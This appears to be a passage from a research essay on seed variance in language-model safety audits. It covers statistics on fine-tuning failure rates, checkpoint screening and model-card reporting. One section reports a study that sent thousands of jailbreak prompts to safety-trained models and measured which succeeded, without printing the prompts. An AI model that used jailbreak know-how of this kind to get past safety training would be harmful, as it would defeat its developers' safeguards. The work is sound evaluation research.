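Researchers have repeated pretraining in models much larger than BERT, but mainly to measure the reliability of benchmark scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports results for ten models with 1 billion weights each, trained with different initial weights and data orders. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy varied greatly on many benchmarks, even when only the initial weights changed, but HellaSwag scores and the models' ability to predict Wikipedia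 text were relatively stable.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) used three seeds for two of their training recipes at 3 billion weights in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the largest repeated pretraining so far, with ten 7-billion-weight models each trained on 210 billion tokens. Only the initial weights differed, so the spread between these models may be smaller than if the data order had changed too.

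These larger experiments test the pretrained models without fine-tuning them. The largest model in the nested grids with real text is BERT-large, which has 340 million weights. Even the 7-billion-weight models are more than 30 times smaller than Qwen3-235B, the smallest open model in which Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment with both fine-tuning seeds.

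## What an audit of one pretrained model can establish

An auditor usually has one trained model to test. The auditor may use the results to judge that model, to predict how new models fine-tuned from its checkpoint will behave, or to judge the training recipe. Each conclusion has its own source of error.

| Subject of the audit | What limits the answer | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
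| The finished model | Variation in its answers, and the choice of test questions | The questioning |
| Future fine-tunes of its checkpoint | The within-pretraining variance of this particular checkpoint | The fine-tuning |
| Other models from the same recipe | Both the between-pretraining and the within-pretraining variance | The pretraining and the fine-tuning |

### The finished model

A finished model's weights are fixed, so neither the pretraining seed nor the fine-tuning seed adds uncertainty to an audit of it. If the model fails a stress test, it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. The auditor needs enough test questions and several answers to each, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

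A model's answers can vary surprisingly widely between repeated tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two tests of the same four checkpoint files on 200 prompts. The models gave one answer per prompt and always chose the most likely next token, which should produce the same answer every time. In one test, a model trained by reinforcement learning gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline model, but in the other it gave them 5.5 points less often. The automated judge was probably not the main cause of this difference, because its repeated verdicts on the same text were unanimous in 98.7% of cases. To account for this variation, the main analysis used eight answers per prompt.

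Sampling several answers from one trained model measures how consistent its answers are, but not how much the pretraining or fine-tuning seed affects its behavior. Retraining every model with several seeds was too expensive for *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, so it instead sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from models that were already trained. The results varied by only a few points, but the paper acknowledges that this check doesn't replace retraining.

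### Future fine-tunes of one checkpoint

Companies that offer fine-tuning run the same setup on each customer's data, so customers get models that nobody has tested. In this case, the auditor needs to know the variance among runs from the checkpoint being fine-tuned, which a published average variance for other checkpoints predicts poorly.

Yang and Park fine-tuned each of seven city models 14 times, and the gap between a model's best and worst run ranged from 0.03 to 0.21. The range of 14 normally distributed scores averages 3.4 standard deviations, so these gaps suggest standard deviations from about 0.01 to 0.06. The average standard deviation over 43 random checkpoints was 0.021, and an auditor who assumed that figure for the most variable of the seven models would underestimate its standard deviation by a factor of three. Fine-tuning the audited checkpoint ten times would estimate its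 own standard deviation, but only roughly, since the true value could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed one.

A mean and a standard deviation can also hide outright failures. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) emphasize how often a run misses a required score. They fine-tuned nine models to detect invented answers, using four amounts of training data and 59 runs for each combination of model and data amount. With 2,000 examples, most runs of RoBERTa-large scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required score, and several scored close to chance. The mean fell between these two groups, where there were almost no runs.

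Ruling out such failures takes many runs. If n runs all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no fine-tuning run fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. This limit applies only to the fine-tuning data used in the test. In one set of experiments, a setup never failed on its original task but failed in most runs on a related one.

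Differences between runs can be large in small chat models too. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a developer's report on a Turkish model with 151 million weights, gives results for three runs of the released recipe on identical data. On one test, the three models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. If all three had the same true failure rate and the trials were independent, a spread this wide would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

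Testing a checkpoint's current behavior doesn't replace these runs, because two checkpoints can behave alike now and respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on a different final 500 million tokens of text, about 1% of its earlier pretraining, and then gave all six the same instruction training. After that, the copies differed by only about a point in refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. But when all six received the same further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, refusals fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had ended on safety-related text. The copies differed in their data, not their seeds, so the experiment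 doesn't measure a seed effect.

### Other models from the same recipe

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes one checkpoint K times and uses the average score to estimate the average of all models from the recipe. The result is the sum of three parts:

average of K runs = overall mean + effect of this pretraining seed + average of K run deviations

The effect of the pretraining seed is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Only the run deviations average out. With B for the between-pretraining variance and W for the within-pretraining variance, the error therefore has variance

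B + W/K

With K runs from each of m checkpoints, both parts shrink and the variance is B/m + W/(mK). For the randomly chosen city models, the two standard deviations are 0.036 and 0.021, which gives these errors:

| Models tested | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, one run | 0.042 |
| One checkpoint, ten runs | 0.037 |
| One checkpoint, unlimited runs | 0.036 |
| Ten checkpoints, one run each | 0.013 |

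Ten runs from one checkpoint estimate the recipe's true average hardly better than one run does, while the same number of runs spread over ten checkpoints cut the error by two thirds. The spread among the ten runs from one checkpoint is also misleadingly small. It implies a standard error of only 0.007, and a 95% interval based on that would contain the true average less than a third of the time.

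Additional fine-tuning runs reduce error more when pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the variance. At the 16% share estimated for BERT-large on HANS, ten runs from one checkpoint halve the error of a single run, but even unlimited runs would leave 40% of it. One run from each of ten separately pretrained checkpoints would leave 32%.

Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning, so the best use of a fixed compute budget is to do several fine-tuning runs from each of a few checkpoints. If one pretraining run takes as much compute as R fine-tuning runs, the error is smallest with about √(R × W/B) runs per checkpoint, where W is the variance between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint and B is the variance between checkpoints. For R = 1,000, that is 18 runs for the city models and about 72 for a test where pretraining accounts for 16% of the variance.

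Auditors often want to know whether a recipe ever produces a certain fault, and the average is irrelevant to that question. The formula for failure rates applies again, with checkpoints in place of runs. If ten checkpoints are free of the fault, up to 26% of the recipe's checkpoints could still have it. If the auditor tests only one checkpoint and it is free of the fault, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing about the recipe unless the auditor has other reasons to think its checkpoints are alike.

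### A grid of safety-trained models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes much closer to a real safety audit, with a nested grid of models about three times the size of BERT-large. Chang, Kuo and colleagues started from 75 public checkpoints with 1 billion weights each, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave each checkpoint the same safety training with two seeds. They then sent each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past safety training), 20 times each, and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

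The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Among models with the same dataset, the pretraining run therefore accounts for 32 / (32 + 19), or 63%, of the variance. This figure is rough because the interval for the 32% alone runs from 16% to 59%.

A single model's non-refusal rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average. Since 63% of the variance was between checkpoints, the standard deviation was about 2.7 points between checkpoints and 2.1 points between safety-training runs on the same checkpoint. Even unlimited safety-training runs on one checkpoint would therefore leave an error of about 2.7 points, while one run on each of three checkpoints would reduce it to 1.99. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points,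 about the same as the error from a single model. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of datasets using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons gave the opposite order to the six-model averages.

The pretraining run matters even more for which prompts succeed. After correction for the limited number of answers, two models' non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same checkpoint and at 0.811 when they came from different pretraining runs on the same data. When the dataset also differed, the correlation fell only slightly further, to 0.779. The earlier formula for disagreement also applies to squared distances between standardized rates, which are proportional to one minus the correlation. It gives a pretraining share of 1 − 0.016 / 0.189, or about 92%.

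An audit's list of successful jailbreaks is therefore largely specific to one checkpoint. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same checkpoint, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. The automated judge missed many refusals, so it overstated the average success rate as 53%, compared with an estimated 28% after a human check. But when two authors labeled answers from four models by hand, models from the same checkpoint still resembled each other more than models from different pretraining runs did.

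Repeating pretraining with the same seed would not preserve an audit's results either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The correlation among models from the three runs was 0.844, barely higher than the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset. The two repeats used the same type of hardware but differed about as much from each other as from the original. Small irregularities in how parallel processors do arithmetic are apparently enough to produce a substantially different model.

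### Testing a remedy for bias

Developers also test models to find out whether a remedy has worked. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 MultiBERTs checkpoints for another 50,000 steps with counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps "he" and "she" in the pretraining text to weaken the link between gender and occupation. Average bias on Winogender fell from 0.423 to 0.261 with almost no change in accuracy, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001.

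Pairing matters because it compares each checkpoint with itself before and after the remedy. If a pretraining seed produces a strongly biased model, much of that bias cancels out when measuring the change.

Suppose a developer instead compares one ordinary model with one treated model from a different pretraining run. Average bias had a standard deviation of 0.11 across checkpoints. If treated checkpoints vary as much, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 0.16, as large as the remedy's effect. The remedy would then look harmful in about one comparison in seven.

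A developer with only one checkpoint can avoid this problem by measuring its bias before and after the treatment. The result shows whether the treatment worked on that checkpoint. It is weaker evidence about other checkpoints, because bias fell clearly for most of the 25 but not all.

Using the altered text from the start of pretraining seemed to lower bias further, but the difference could easily have been due to chance in the unpaired comparison described earlier (p = 0.132). If Sellam and colleagues had resampled only the seeds, they would have obtained p = 0.005 and might have recommended full retraining, which takes about 1,700 TPU-hours per model.

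The lower p-value concerns only whether new seeds would show the same difference on the same 60 occupations. More checkpoints would not have settled whether the difference also holds for other occupations, and a larger test would have helped more. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the occupations and treated the 25 seeds as fixed, p was still 0.053.

### When nobody can repeat the pretraining

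Few developers could pretrain a frontier model ten times for an audit. Even the ten 7-billion-parameter runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours each, according to Chang and colleagues.

Many audits don't require knowing what another pretraining seed would have produced, such as when a developer releases only one checkpoint and models fine-tuned from it. Relying on one checkpoint becomes a problem when the developer pretrains again, or when someone claims that a training method makes models safe in general. Repeating the pretraining is expensive, but that doesn't make one checkpoint better evidence for such a claim. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress-test result should be applied only to the checkpoint tested, and that claims about architectures or learning algorithms need results from several seeds.

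Smaller models are the most direct substitute, because a developer can afford to pretrain them repeatedly. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison on one dataset at three sizes. Sharing a checkpoint raised the correlation between two models by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, so over this range a small model would have been a fair guide to a larger one. The BERT results give less support for using small models, because the pretraining share of disagreement on MNLI fell from 33% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. It isn't known how either trend continues at the size of current frontier models.

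Another way to save compute would be to repeat only the last part of pretraining from a saved checkpoint, much as Lu and colleagues did with different data. This would probably miss most of the seed effect, because the copies would share all but the last stretch of training. In the city models, much of the difference between runs was already present at an earlier checkpoint.

A developer could also screen a checkpoint by using a measurement that takes little compute to predict how its fine-tunes will generalize. Yang and Park's 278 city models allow a comparison of several screening methods. Fifteen of the models (5%) count as good, meaning their cross-group accuracy is at least 0.30.

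| Measurement | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Nothing extra | 2 of the 27 best-ranked models were good (7%) |
| Linear probe for the answer | One pass through the frozen model | 7 of the 27 best-ranked were good (26%) |
| Within-group accuracy early in fine-tuning | The first 4% of a fine-tuning run | Already ranked models roughly by later generalization |
| Within-group accuracy under restricted fine-tuning | A full run that limits changes to the representation | AUC of 0.95 for separating models that generalized from those that did not |

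None of these needs out-of-distribution test questions, which helps if the auditor doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect. But a developer who relied on the probe would choose a poor checkpoint three times out of four. The probe may not be better than the loss, because the 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

Even with an AUC of 0.95 (95% of pairwise comparisons correct), a cutoff on the score could accept many failures because most of the checkpoints were poor. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff could accept 88% of the models that generalize and 12% of those that don't. Only 22% of the city models generalized under ordinary fine-tuning, so about a third of the accepted models would be failures.

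These methods also require checkpoints with known outcomes to interpret a score. Yang and Park had 278 for interpreting their probe scores, but a developer with a single pretrained model has nothing to compare its score with. Evidence from real text is also limited. Of the ten larger Pythia models, the one with the best out-of-distribution score under restricted fine-tuning was among the weakest under ordinary fine-tuning. Even a perfect screening method would predict only the fine-tunes of the checkpoint it measures, not how often the recipe produces a good checkpoint.

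### What published evaluations repeat

Public documentation rarely covers more than one training run. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) of 300 popular fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Three of the cards reported results from more than one run, and none reported how often training fails. In a random sample of 200 of the cards, more than half gave the exact seed, usually 42, the training software's default. But the seed is of little use to anyone repeating the training on different data or hardware.

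According to two model cards, the released model was the best of three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a single repeat of such a recipe will probably score lower than the published result.

Safety research has similar gaps. Chang and colleagues note that the jailbreak benchmarks, red-teaming studies and analyses of refusal they cite each tested a single checkpoint. They knew of no earlier study that had applied the same safety training to models from several pretraining runs on the same data and compared the results. Studies of emergent misalignment have repeated the fine-tuning, but they started from released checkpoints. The developer of *ufakzeka-1* did adopt three seeds for each round of training, after three runs differed by six points on a helpfulness test. The last fourteen checkpoints, which covered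 several recipes, had differed by only seven.

Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish a "recipe card" with each model. It would list the required score, the number of runs including discarded ones, how many missed the required score, and an upper limit on the failure rate. Customers of a fine-tuning service would get much of the information they need from this card. But because the pretrained model is a fixed part of the recipe, even a complete card applies only to fine-tunes of a single checkpoint.
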